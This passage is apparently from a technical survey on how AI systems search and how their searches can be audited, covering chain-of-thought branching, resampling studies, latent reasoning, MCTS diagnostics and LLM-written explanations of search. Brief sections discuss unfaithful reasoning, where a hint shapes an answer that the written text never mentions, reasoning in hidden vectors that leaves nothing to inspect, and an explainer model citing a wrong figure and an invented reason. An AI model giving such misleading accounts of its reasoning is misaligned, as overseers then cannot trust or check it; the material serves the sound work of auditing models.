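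Overrated steps are a worse problem in training than in the searches described so far. A search can only choose among the steps a fixed generator writes, whereas training changes the generator so that it writes more of the steps the scorer overrates. For mathematics and programming tasks, DeepSeek replaced the learned scorer with rules, such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running the program on test cases.

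DeepSeek tried to train a language model with tree search, using a loop like AlphaZero's. A language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a chess player has moves, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore. This limit could leave the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The loop also depends on an accurate value model, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train one that could judge partial answers in enough detail.

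The paper gives no figures for either attempt and says the failures don't prove that the methods can't work. It notes that process reward models can help rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search can improve answers when a trained value model is already available. R1 could still benefit from a good way of choosing among its answers. On AIME 2024, it solved 79.8 per cent of problems with one attempt and 86.7 per cent with a majority vote, but at least one of 64 attempts was right for 90 per cent of problems.

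### What a score reveals

If a program saves every candidate and its score, a reader can see which ones the scorer dropped and how close each came to the cutoff. The reader can also run rollouts from the saved text of a dropped candidate to find out whether it was workable. As with MITS, a candidate that the language model never wrote has no score.

A low score could mean that the scorer detected an arithmetic mistake, or just that the step is unlike anything in its training data, and the score alone doesn't show which. The meaning of the number also depends on the scorer. A score of 0.9 from a process reward model may mean that a step is probably correct, even if it only restates the problem. From an outcome value model, 0.9 means that the solution will probably end in the right answer when a particular language model finishes it. An outcome value model should therefore give a low score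 to a clever approach that this language model usually fails to complete, even if a better one could.

The survivors' scores are also too high on average, because the search favors candidates whose scores err upward. In the example with one workable prefix and 63 dead ends, the top score averages a little over 0.9, while a perfect scorer would give that top-scoring prefix only about 0.55 on average. A scorer can therefore look accurate on randomly chosen candidates and still be badly wrong about the ones a search keeps. Checking a scorer requires separate rollouts from kept and dropped candidates, at early steps as well as late ones.

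## What can be seen when a model searches within its own chain of thought?

A program that runs a beam search can save every candidate and its score, but when a reasoning model searches in its own chain of thought, the main record is the text it writes.

Suppose a model has to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. It might write 8 × 3 = 24, write that it still has to use the other 3 and 8, and then write "Wait". It might then try 8 / 3, subtract the result from 3 to get 1/3, and divide the remaining 8 by 1/3 to get 24. This text contains a proposal, an evaluation, a return to the start and a new proposal. The network produced all four in the same way, by giving a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far.

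When a model searches within its own chain of thought, the same network proposes ideas and decides which to pursue. In AlphaZero, the network supplies the priors, but a hand-written formula decides when a neglected move gets its first visit. In a chain of thought, the chance of returning to an idea is the chance that the model writes words that return to it. There are no visit counts, and nothing guarantees that every idea gets explored. There is also no stored set of candidates, so an idea the model never writes down leaves no record in the text. However, the model can use what it found on one branch when it works on another, because the whole history stays in its context.

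### The Meta Chain-of-Thought argument

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that developers should train models to write this kind of text, which they call a Meta Chain-of-Thought. Their argument starts from what textbooks leave out. A published solution to a hard problem gives the steps that worked, but not the attempts that led the solver to them. They write the full process as

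question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, answer)

where the *s* terms are the published steps and the *z* terms are the unpublished thoughts. A model that learns only from published solutions has to go straight from the question to *s₁*, which can be very hard even if every later step is easy.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one of a finite set of points, no three in a straight line. When it meets another point, that point becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to say whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and starts with a line that has about half the points on each side. As this line turns, it must at some moment become parallel to a similar halving line through any other chosen point. Both lines then split the points in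 the same way, so they are the same line, which passes through the chosen point.

Only a handful of contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools, such as the outline of the set of points, without success. Nothing in the opening step shows why a halving line would help, and the successful contestants found it by experimenting with drawings. Xiang and colleagues propose giving models examples of such exploration, with each search written out as one text, and then using reinforcement learning to improve the model's own searching.

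Much of this is conjecture. Xiang and colleagues present the missing exploration as a theory of why models fail on hard problems, and they call the need to model it a hypothesis. They also argue that OpenAI's o1 models already search this way. They cite a set of competition problems on which o1's lead over most other models grew with difficulty, while models outside the o1 series wrote solutions about as long as human ones. This is compatible with search, but o1 could also have done better by checking a single line of reasoning more carefully.

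*TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) provides a partial test. It compares two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained only on correct solutions and the other on complete searches, including dead ends, written as one text. Training on searches raised success on the Game of 24 from 17 to 47 per cent. For models trained on smaller grids, it raised success at finding a route on a 20-by-20 grid from 33.0 to 81.1 per cent. It made no difference on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K (55.8 and 55.9 per cent). This fits the argument that ordinary solutions already show how to solve simple problems. But poorer training material may also explain the lack of improvement, because the GSM8K searches came from another language model's samples, while a program could generate the complete search tree for the two puzzles.

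### Which earlier step?

When a model says it will "try a different approach", a reader may not be able to tell how far back it has gone. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) studied whether this ambiguity also affects the model. The tasks were stacking blocks (Blocks World), finding routes through a 10-by-10 grid, and solving Sokoban puzzles with two boxes.

One of Kang and colleagues' grid examples starts in row 7, column 6. The model moves up to (6,6) and again to (5,6), where it finds a wall on the left. In the ordinary format, the next entry gives only an action, left, and the resulting cell, (6,5). The model can't reach that cell by moving left from (5,6), so it must have gone back to (6,6) first, but the entry doesn't record this. Their alternative format numbers every state and adds a *parent pointer*, the number of the state each move starts from.

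In this task, the pointer adds no information, because a left move that ends at (6,5) can only have started at (6,6). It saves the model from working out the starting position. When a trace is written in ordinary prose, a reader often can't infer which earlier step a new step continues from.

Kang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) to imitate conventional searches in each format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct plans, with a small deduction for each expansion. For comparison, they ran a conventional best-first search in which the same language model, trained to score moves, rated each possible move without seeing the rest of the search. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the average number of expansions.

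| Task | Conventional search | Ordinary trace | Trace with parent pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 99.8% / 8.6 | 97.3% / 8.3 | 100% / 7.3 |
| Grid routes | 100% / 17.0 | 94.9% / 14.8 | 100% / 14.3 |
| Sokoban | 99.1% / 64.1 | 85.9% / 63.5 | 89.6% / 52.8 |

With ordinary traces, the model solved fewer problems than the conventional search in every task, even though it had access to the whole history. With parent pointers, it caught up in two of the three tasks. In Sokoban it still made illegal moves, which the conventional search could not do because a program calculated the result of each move. When Kang and colleagues blocked illegal moves, the model solved 98.9 per cent of the levels with 54.7 expansions. They could do this only for traces with parent pointers, because a program, like a person checking the trace by hand, needs to know where a move starts to tell whether it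 is legal.

The model also failed in a way that a conventional search avoids. In 94 per cent of its failures on grid routes with ordinary traces, it had reached the goal in its written search but then copied the route incorrectly into its final plan. In Sokoban, such mistakes caused 71 per cent of failures with ordinary traces and 45 per cent with parent pointers.

Kang and colleagues tested one small model on puzzles with exact rules, so it isn't clear how much parent pointers would help in open-ended reasoning, where an analyst usually has to rebuild the tree afterwards. *ReJump* (2025) prompts a language model to match passages of a trace to the nodes of a tree, and to label each move as derivation, backtracking or verification. *ARBOR* (2026) also tracks repeated attempts. In one number puzzle, one sentence of the trace contained 3 × 8, 4 × 6 and 12 + 12, which ARBOR recorded as three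 branches. At step 50, the model tried (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), got 30 and rejected it. When the model later repeated this attempt, ARBOR matched it to the closed branch instead of counting a new one.

The analyst reconstructs a tree of this kind from the chain of thought, and if they match a passage to the wrong node, the tree will be wrong about what the model went back to. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that reflect on their own mistakes, uses a tree throughout its proofs but notes that the tree is only notation, while the model itself just continues a text.

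### Making the tree explicit

Kim and colleagues' method, Tree-Structured Language Modeling (TSLM), has the model list several next steps at once. After each step, the model writes a marker that classifies it as viable, a dead end or the goal. For each viable step, a program then gives the model a separate text to continue, which contains the steps that led there but nothing from unrelated branches.

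The table shows the percentage of problems solved by TSLM, by models trained on a single text, and by Tree of Thoughts, which had 100 attempts per problem while the others had one.

| Task | Correct solutions only | Whole search in one text | TSLM | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0 | 47.0 | 100 | 32.0 |
| 20-by-20 grid | 33.0 | 81.1 | 91.5 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K | 55.8 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 62.3 |

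The most useful comparison is between the second and third columns of figures, because both models learned from searches that included failures. Separating the branches more than doubled success on the Game of 24 and brought smaller improvements on the other tasks. Tree of Thoughts used the model trained only on correct solutions, which had not been trained on the searches that TSLM learned from. (The paper's table gives Tree of Thoughts 32 per cent on the Game of 24, but its text gives 17 per cent.)

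TSLM's record shows every step the model listed and how it marked each one. But the program never continues from a step marked as a dead end, and it keeps at most five steps per state.

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies an explicit tree to longer tasks, such as researching a question across many documents or repairing software. A program saves the state of the work at intervals, along with a short summary written by the model. The model then reads all the summaries, chooses a saved state to resume, and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program restores that state, and the model carries out the instruction without seeing the other branches. The program records each decision, including the exact state resumed and the instruction given.

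After reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model using TreeFlex answered 48.8 per cent of 150 difficult research questions, averaged over eight attempts at each. The same base model scored 41.5 per cent when it kept everything in one running history, and 42.8 per cent with FoldAgent, which handles subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report of each. On 500 software repair tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model resolved 54.9 per cent with TreeFlex and 43.3 per cent with FoldAgent, or 45.2 per cent when FoldAgent was given a prompt encouraging it to divide up the work.

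TreeFlex used much more computation. It made about 30 searches and document reads per research question, compared with 5 for the single history and 13 for FoldAgent. Its software repairs took 29 minutes on average, compared with 6 for FoldAgent. Extra calls alone don't seem to explain its lead, because a majority vote among five attempts with a single history used 27 calls and scored only 44.0 per cent. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and the systems also differed in their prompts and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree.

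The amount of visible branching was a poor guide to success. Three versions of TreeFlex, trained with different weightings of the same data, branched in 59, 66 and 83 per cent of searches by the end of training and scored 48.8, 48.4 and 46.7 per cent respectively. In software repair, training reduced the share of attempts that returned to an earlier state from 43.0 to 12.2 per cent, while the success rate rose from 51.1 to 54.9 per cent. A model may go back less often because it has learned to choose better the first time.

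The record shows which state the model resumed, but not why. The model also chooses from summaries, so it may neglect a branch whose summary omits an important document.

### Did the written branches matter?

A model can write out an alternative that has no effect on its answer. Resampling tests for this by replacing a sentence and letting the model continue. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling on a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and collected one right and one wrong response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

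For each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, the model usually writes something else in the sentence's place. If the replacement means the same as the original, the comparison reveals little, so they kept only the continuations in which the meaning was different. The sentence's importance is the divergence between the two sets of answers:

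importance = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here *p(a)* is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* without the sentence, and *q(a)* is the share with it. If the model gets the right answer 30 per cent of the time without the sentence and 80 per cent with it, and its wrong answer is always the same, the importance is about 0.58. If the sentence doesn't change these shares, the importance is zero.

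In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. It rose sharply in sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 bits. The model then pointed out the conflict with its earlier 20, checked its arithmetic, and explained that leading zeros don't count.

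An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has only just begun the conversion and can't yet use the result. Across all the responses, calculations ranked as the most important sentences in the older test. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that announce a return to an earlier step. Once the response sets out a plan to convert to decimal, the model will usually do the same calculation whatever the wording. A smaller model based on Llama showed the same pattern. Bogdan and colleagues also compared these results with two measures based on the network's attention to earlier sentences, and found modest agreement.

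A doubt can influence later steps without correcting a mistake. Another problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It then wrote that this was "quite a large difference", which raised the chance of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points, but the final answer was still wrong. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and the right answer is 90.

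Resampling also reveals ideas that the original text left out. If 30 of 100 continuations try a different plan, that plan was a real possibility at that point. The set of continuations is the nearest equivalent to a candidate set, though an idea with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one continuation will be missing from all 100 about 37 per cent of the time. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations from each sentence of a typical 4,200-token response come to roughly 30 million tokens.

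A low importance score can be misleading. If the model drops a plan but writes it again three sentences later, the answer stays the same and the original sentence looks unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient such content is. Importance estimates are also unreliable for sentences that the model nearly always writes in some form. Bogdan and colleagues warn that there may then be fewer than ten continuations with a different meaning to compare.

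Resampling shows whether a sentence influenced the answer, but not whether the written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached the answer. Suppose a question contains a hint that the answer is B, and the hint leads the model to write a calculation that arrives at B. Replacing the calculation may well change the answer, so it would count as important under resampling. But if the text never mentioned the hint, it would still give the reader the wrong explanation. To find the hint's effect, someone would have to suspect it and run the model on the question without the hint.

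The text can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. Bogdan and colleagues left out the part of each response that came after the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer. A model may still write out alternatives there, but they are very unlikely to change the answer.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it out. They pass a *hidden vector*, a long list of numbers, from one step to the next, and turn it into words only at the end. This saves the work of generating text, but leaves no sentences to read or resample for those steps.

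In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden vector through the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can produce an answer after any pass. Cui and Ye recorded the probability of each answer after each of 30 passes, on 260 four-option questions.

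One question says that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are. The model first spread its probability over all four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later did the same and was the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. The abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question 72 per cent of the time. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 per cent, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 per cent, so one third is a fairer comparison.

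The model also took 54 per cent more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract reports this as a 54 per cent reduction for the easier questions, but the correct figure is about 35 per cent.) When no option was right, the probabilities stayed spread across the options to the end.

It is less certain that backtracking helped. Cui and Ye report 34 per cent higher accuracy in cases with backtracking than in those without, but the two groups contained different cases, and only 52 per cent of the switches ended on the right answer. Because the question supplied all four options, the study shows a model changing its preference among given candidates, not generating new branches.

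*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested two other designs, Coconut and CODI, which replace written steps with a series of hidden vectors, six in these tests. Earlier work had argued that Coconut solves logic puzzles by exploring many branches in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the reasoning early and found that, on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their steps to reach their final answer.

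On one of these sets, Coconut scored 98.0 per cent with GPT-2, compared with 76.0 for a version that answered immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could each answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in hidden vectors. With this training, immediate answers were as accurate as Coconut's on both sets and within 0.4 points of CODI's. The earlier advantage probably came from the training rather than from a search while answering.

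Arithmetic problems did require the hidden vectors. One asks for the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted the hidden vectors into words and numbers, the top-ranked results included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the total. They found a complete standard solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, if they also allowed numbers taken from the question. They found one in 24 to 36 per cent of wrongly answered problems. The best of five solutions borrowed from other problems matched only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so the method did not simply find any solution it was used to search for.

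They also looked for solutions without knowing the standard one, by changing a number in the question and checking whether the corresponding hidden result changed as it should. They ran three such checks per step. On 460 suitable problems, this confirmed a full solution for 93 per cent of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when one check per step had to succeed, and for 67 per cent when all three had to. The rate was much lower for wrong answers, which are the ones an inspector most needs to explain.

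Both studies found that people can read meaningful intermediate results from hidden vectors in small models, but they differ on whether the extra steps do anything. Each of Cui and Ye's readings is the answer the model would have given if stopped at that pass, so when the reading switches, later passes have changed the answer. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's logic puzzles, stopping early changed almost nothing. The results don't contradict each other, because the designs and tasks were different, but hidden steps in one model are not evidence that another model is searching.

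Neither study shows that the model used the particular contents the researchers decoded. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say so about their own results, and add that Coconut and CODI may be unusually easy to read because they learned from correct written solutions. A model that learned to reason in hidden vectors without such examples might not use steps people would recognise.

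## What does the record of a search show, and what does it leave out?

Anyone who saves the search tree from AlphaZero or a similar program can work out from the priors and visit counts how closely the search followed the network's proposals. When a search happens inside hidden vectors rather than in an explicit tree, researchers have to decode those vectors before they can say anything about it.

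### Three measures from one position

Suppose a search of 1,000 simulations ends with these figures for five legal moves:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Share of visits | Share × ln(share / prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 300 | 0.30 | −0.208 |
| B | 0.25 | 620 | 0.62 | 0.563 |
| C | 0.10 | 70 | 0.07 | −0.025 |
| D | 0.04 | 10 | 0.01 | −0.014 |
| E | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program plays B, which has the most visits. B's *prior rank* is 2, because the network gave only A a higher probability. An auditor can see from this rank that the search changed the choice. With prior ranks from thousands of positions, the auditor can also calculate how often the program would have played the same move without searching. If it nearly always plays the network's first choice, the network may be excellent, or the search may be too short to correct it.

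The *entropy* of the prior measures how widely the network spread its probability:

entropy = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

The entropy here is 1.06 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), about the same as for 2.9 equally likely moves. Five equally likely moves would give 1.61, and a network that was certain of one move would give 0. An auditor can use the entropy to find positions where the search started with very few serious options, but not to judge whether those options were good.

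The last column of the table adds up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the visits from the prior, about 0.32 nats. Most of it comes from B, whose share of the visits was two and a half times its prior. A low divergence is ambiguous in the same way as a prior rank of 1, because the search may have confirmed the network's preferences or been too short to overturn them.

Move E was not visited, so it would add nothing to the divergence even if it were the best move on the board. An auditor should therefore list the unvisited moves separately. E also has no value estimate, so the record doesn't show whether or why it was worse than B.

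The record can show why the search never reached E if it includes the settings of the selection formula. If *c* is 1.5 and untried moves count as 0, E's score at the end was 1.5 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.47. If the last simulation went to B, B's value was at least about 0.45. With B's value at 0.5, the search would have first visited E after about 1,200 simulations. The search never reached E because of E's low prior, B's good results and the limit of 1,000 simulations, none of which is evidence about E itself.

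### When a search overrules its network

A large divergence can occur even when the search has not corrected the network. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They gave it Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study that almost no one at a 1987 tournament solved except the former world champion Mikhail Tal. White can force checkmate in 15 moves, starting with a knight check and giving up the same knight on the third move.

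Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. It spent 92.5 per cent of them on a different knight move, a capture with a prior of 15.8 per cent. The winning check had a prior of 7.4 per cent and also got 7.4 per cent of the search. The divergence is about 1.6 nats, five times that of the example above, and nearly all of it reflects a growing preference for a wrong move. (Oddly, the capture isn't among the five best-rated moves that the paper lists for Leela. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.)

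Maharaj and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the priors and partly to the puzzle, because the sacrifice looks bad until the search reaches the mate. When they played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million positions. The original search had spent about 4.4 million positions on that move (7.4 per cent of 60 million), so Leela may have stopped close to the solution. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a search that starts one move later can divide its effort differently.

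Final totals also omit the order of events. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) recorded statistics during long searches by KataGo, a Go program derived from AlphaZero. In one endgame problem, KataGo began to prefer a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but with a longer search that move's value fell again and KataGo switched to a losing one. The final visit counts alone would not show that it had earlier preferred the winning move. Saving the statistics at intervals would show this without storing every simulation.

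### Candidate recall and regret

Prior rank, entropy and divergence describe what the network proposed and how the search used it. To judge whether the proposals were good, an auditor needs positions where a good action is already known. *Candidate recall* is the share of these positions in which the candidate set includes a known good action. If a program samples 32 actions in each of 100 positions, and the sample includes a winning action in 80 of the positions, its recall is 80 per cent.

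AlphaZero's candidate set includes every legal move, so it makes more sense to count only the moves that got some minimum number of visits. The choice of minimum matters because a single visit gives only the network's first estimate. A program with high recall can still choose badly. Leela examined over 4 million positions after the winning move in Plaskett's puzzle, so that move would pass any reasonable minimum, and Leela's error was in selecting a move.

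*Regret* measures how much a choice cost. The auditor runs a wider search, for example with more simulations or with a uniform proposal in place of the learned one, and calculates

regret = value of the best move − value of the chosen move

Both values should come from the wider search, since the original estimate of the chosen move may also be wrong. If the wider search gives E a value of 0.7 and B a value of 0.5, choosing B has a regret of 0.2.

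Like recall, regret is only as reliable as the reference answer. In the Go problem where KataGo switched to a losing move, an auditor who used the longer search as the reference would assign regret to the winning move and none to the losing one. In another problem, where White has only one winning move, KataGo never rated any move's chance of winning above 40 per cent. After 25,600 visits, it gave almost all further visits to a losing move that had started with a low prior, so doubling the number of visits again would not have produced a better reference.

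Husna and Müller could identify these mistakes because they had an exact solver, which divides certain Go endgames into independent local battles, solves each one, and combines the results. They used it to check KataGo on 22 textbook problems in which White can win by half a point. Averaged over five runs, the stronger of two networks chose a winning move in 12.8 problems without searching and 16.2 with 100 visits, so overruling the network helped on average with a short search. As they raised the budget to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then declined.

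Chess has *tablebases*, which are databases of exact results for positions with few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used them to count Leela's errors in endgames with three and four pieces, with and without search. For short forced mates, a conventional chess program can often supply the answer. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game in which Leela missed a forced mate in five because its network favoured a check elsewhere, and notes that a conventional search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. Neither source of correct answers is available for an unrestricted middlegame, a long proof or a route through a city.

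Even with an exact solver, researchers must decide what counts as a good action. In 125 of Husna and Müller's positions, the stronger network chose a winning move 92.6 per cent of the time without searching. By a stricter standard, choosing a move with the greatest local gain, it succeeded only 82.4 per cent of the time. On another set of 345 positions, the figures were 100 and 72.8 per cent. Many of the easier positions also had between four and ten winning moves, so a set of candidates could easily include one by chance.

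### Disagreement between policy and value

An easier diagnostic compares the program's outputs with each other, so it needs no reference answer. AlphaZero's loss function penalises errors in values and move probabilities, but has no term that makes the two agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found positions in noughts and crosses where the network favoured a winning move while predicting a loss.

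To measure the disagreement, they turned the network's value estimates into a second policy. If *v(a)* is the estimate for the position after move *a*, the second policy is

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

where the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. The disagreement is the divergence of the program's usual policy from π_v. They define the usual policy by the visit counts, so the measure compares the value estimates with the outcome of the search, and not directly with the priors.

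The result stays above zero even when the policy and values agree completely. Suppose one move wins, four lose, and the network values them correctly at 1 and −1. The formula gives the winning move only 65 per cent, so if the search puts all its visits on that move, the disagreement is still 0.43 nats. Comparing two networks on the same positions is therefore safer than interpreting one score alone.

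Grupen and colleagues tested the measure on solved games, so they could also see which predictions were wrong. AlphaZero learned to play noughts and crosses optimally, but its value estimate was badly wrong in about 4 per cent of all legal positions, usually ones it had seen rarely or never in training. They describe these errors as masked by search, because the program's results did not reveal them.

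To find problems in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made the program play the move that its own search ranked lowest, which led to positions it had rarely explored in training. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, this produced 52,768 different endgame positions with a poor value estimate. A 4-by-4 version of noughts and crosses produced 10,241. The average disagreement in these positions was 0.975 nats in Connect Four and 1.41 in noughts and crosses. Because they kept only the positions with poor estimates, these averages don't show how common the problem is in normal play.

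They then changed the training so that the program sometimes chose moves by value alone. They also added rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. On the same difficult positions, the disagreement fell to 0.425 nats in Connect Four and 0.327 in noughts and crosses. The value estimates also became more accurate, with their average squared error falling from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four and from 2.63 to 1.20 in noughts and crosses.

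An auditor can use disagreement between the prior and the value to choose positions for closer study, though it doesn't show which one is wrong. They can learn less from agreement, because both can be wrong about the same move. In Plaskett's puzzle, for example, Leela gave the winning move a low prior and a poor value.

### Explaining a search to its users

Most people who rely on a search won't calculate divergences. In 2020, Baier and Kaisers proposed *explainable search*, a field that would explain a program's choice by describing the possible futures it explored and how it compared them. They distinguish this from explaining everything a policy does, and from explaining one decision without its consequences. A chess student who asks about a bishop move doesn't want a general account of how the program plays, or just a picture with the important squares highlighted. Baier and Kaisers expect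 such explanations to be conversations, with follow-up questions and changes of plan. They also want users to be able to give the program information, because the supervisor of a rescue robot may have reports that the robot lacks.

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for a service in which passengers book rides on shared vehicles. A tree search assigns each passenger to a vehicle. The explainer turns a question into a logical formula and checks it against the tree. For "Will the passenger arrive late?", the formula is

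AG (estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowed delay)

*AG* means that the condition must hold in every state on every path. A template then turns the result into sentences. One example explanation is that delays occur in about 10 per cent of cases and last 23 minutes on average, because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first. If the user asks about a vehicle that the search barely considered, the program runs more simulations from that branch before answering.

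An and colleagues tested the explanations with 82 people, about 40 per cent of whom knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search. They saw five planning scenarios and rated three kinds of explanation: the sentences, a map, and a drawing of the search tree. On average, they found the sentences the most understandable, satisfying and complete, and the most useful for judging the planner's reliability. The advantage was larger among people without technical knowledge. These ratings were opinions, and the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone spot a bad plan.

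Some of the templates also describe the percentage of delays in the tree as the chance that the passenger will be late. The two can differ because the program calculates the percentage from the states in the tree, and the search adds more states to branches that look promising. If 10 per cent of these states include a delay, the passenger's chance of being late is not necessarily 10 per cent.

Kowalski and colleagues get more material for explanations from *enhancements*, features that programmers normally add to tree search to make it stronger. One records each move's average result over all simulated games, whatever the position. Another does the same for pairs of consecutive moves, which shows how well a move works as a reply. In one position in the board game Breakthrough, the program chose a move that averaged 0.28 overall but 0.72 as a reply to the opponent's last move. These averages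 made it possible to explain that three other moves were better in general, but this one was by far the best reply.

Another enhancement stores the best and worst results still possible below each move. When both are a win, the move is proven to win, and this reason for choosing it doesn't depend on estimates. A related method estimates how much work it would take to prove a win for each side, and a large imbalance is a further clue about who is doing better. These methods would also work in a search with a learned proposal, since they rely on finished games inside the tree. The averages over simulated games are harder to get, because AlphaZero replaces those games with its value estimate.

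Kowalski and colleagues' program works with Ludii, a system that includes more than 1,400 games, and needs no knowledge of a particular game's strategy. They present example positions but no user test or measure of accuracy. Their Gomoku explanation, which listed 95 moves with higher estimates than the chosen move, shows why a test would be useful. It describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins, and gives one an estimated 100 per cent chance of winning. But the search ran only 4,671 simulations, of which 1,111 went to the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. Some of the "likely wins" probably rest on a few lucky simulations. The explanation doesn't mention how many simulations each move received, so a reader could think the program had passed up a certain win.

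### Answers from a language model

Templates limit what a user can ask, so later systems use language models. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the transport setting and the logical checks but had a language model interpret the questions and write the answers. Questions about a specific decision fall into 26 types, each with worked examples that show the model how to write the formula. For general questions, the program looks up background passages on the service and the algorithm.

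The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and ran each one three times, with no users taking part. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, 25.8 per cent of Llama 3.1's answers were rated consistent when the model was used alone, and 67.9 per cent when it was given evidence from the tree. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3 and 72.1 per cent. The paper doesn't state how much of the tree the models were given when used alone, so part of the gain may come from having more information. Even with the evidence, more than a quarter of the answers were rated inconsistent, although the measure is itself a trained model and makes mistakes.

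Lu and colleagues also removed the formulas. Their program can extend a saved tree before answering, and a language model, Llama 3.3, writes each answer directly from the visits, values and estimated risks in the tree. Their test used FrozenLake, a grid game in which a character crosses slippery ice and must avoid holes.

The model was better at identifying the type of question (18 of 21) and the state (20 of 21) than the action. Lu and colleagues also checked by keyword whether each answer mentioned the agent's decision, the risks and the action in question. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The paper's text and table disagree on some of the separate counts; for instance, the text says 15 answers mentioned the agent's action and the table says 16. Lu and colleagues did not run a user study, and they call the results preliminary.

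The model's sample answer about why the agent moved left shows how a fluent explanation can go beyond the record. It cites a higher risk of moving down, 34.1 per cent, but a list later in the same answer puts the risk at 78.4 per cent for moving down and 58.4 per cent for moving left. If the first figure were right, moving down would have been safer, and the explanation would be wrong. The answer also leaves out the fourth direction without saying why. A keyword check would miss the wrong number because the answer does mention risk.

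The answer also gives risk as the reason the agent rejected the other moves. Ordinary tree search chooses moves by their visit counts and values, so the danger of falling into a hole affects the choice only by lowering those values. The model may have added a reason that sounds natural to a person but played no separate part in the choice.

The case for these explanations is that they include recorded numbers, which let a reader catch such errors. The sample answer gives a total value of −265.91 over 363 visits for moving left, and dividing the total by the visits confirms the stated average of −0.733. A program could compare every number in an explanation with the saved tree and reject any sentence that doesn't match. It could also require a visit count beside each estimate, which would have helped with the Gomoku example.

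To test whether the search ignored E because of its low prior, somebody has to raise the prior, run the search again and see whether it visits E, because checking the recorded numbers can't establish the cause. That experiment can confirm the effect of the 0.01, but it can't explain why the network produced that value. The same table could come from a network that had learned to recognise a flaw in E or from one that had no similar position in its training data.

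## What have researchers found inside networks that propose moves?

The network calculates move E's prior of 0.01 through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have studied the activations of networks that play chess, Hex and Sokoban, and have found many concepts that human players use. In some networks, they have also found information about later moves in the network's preferred line.

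### Probing, patching and ablation

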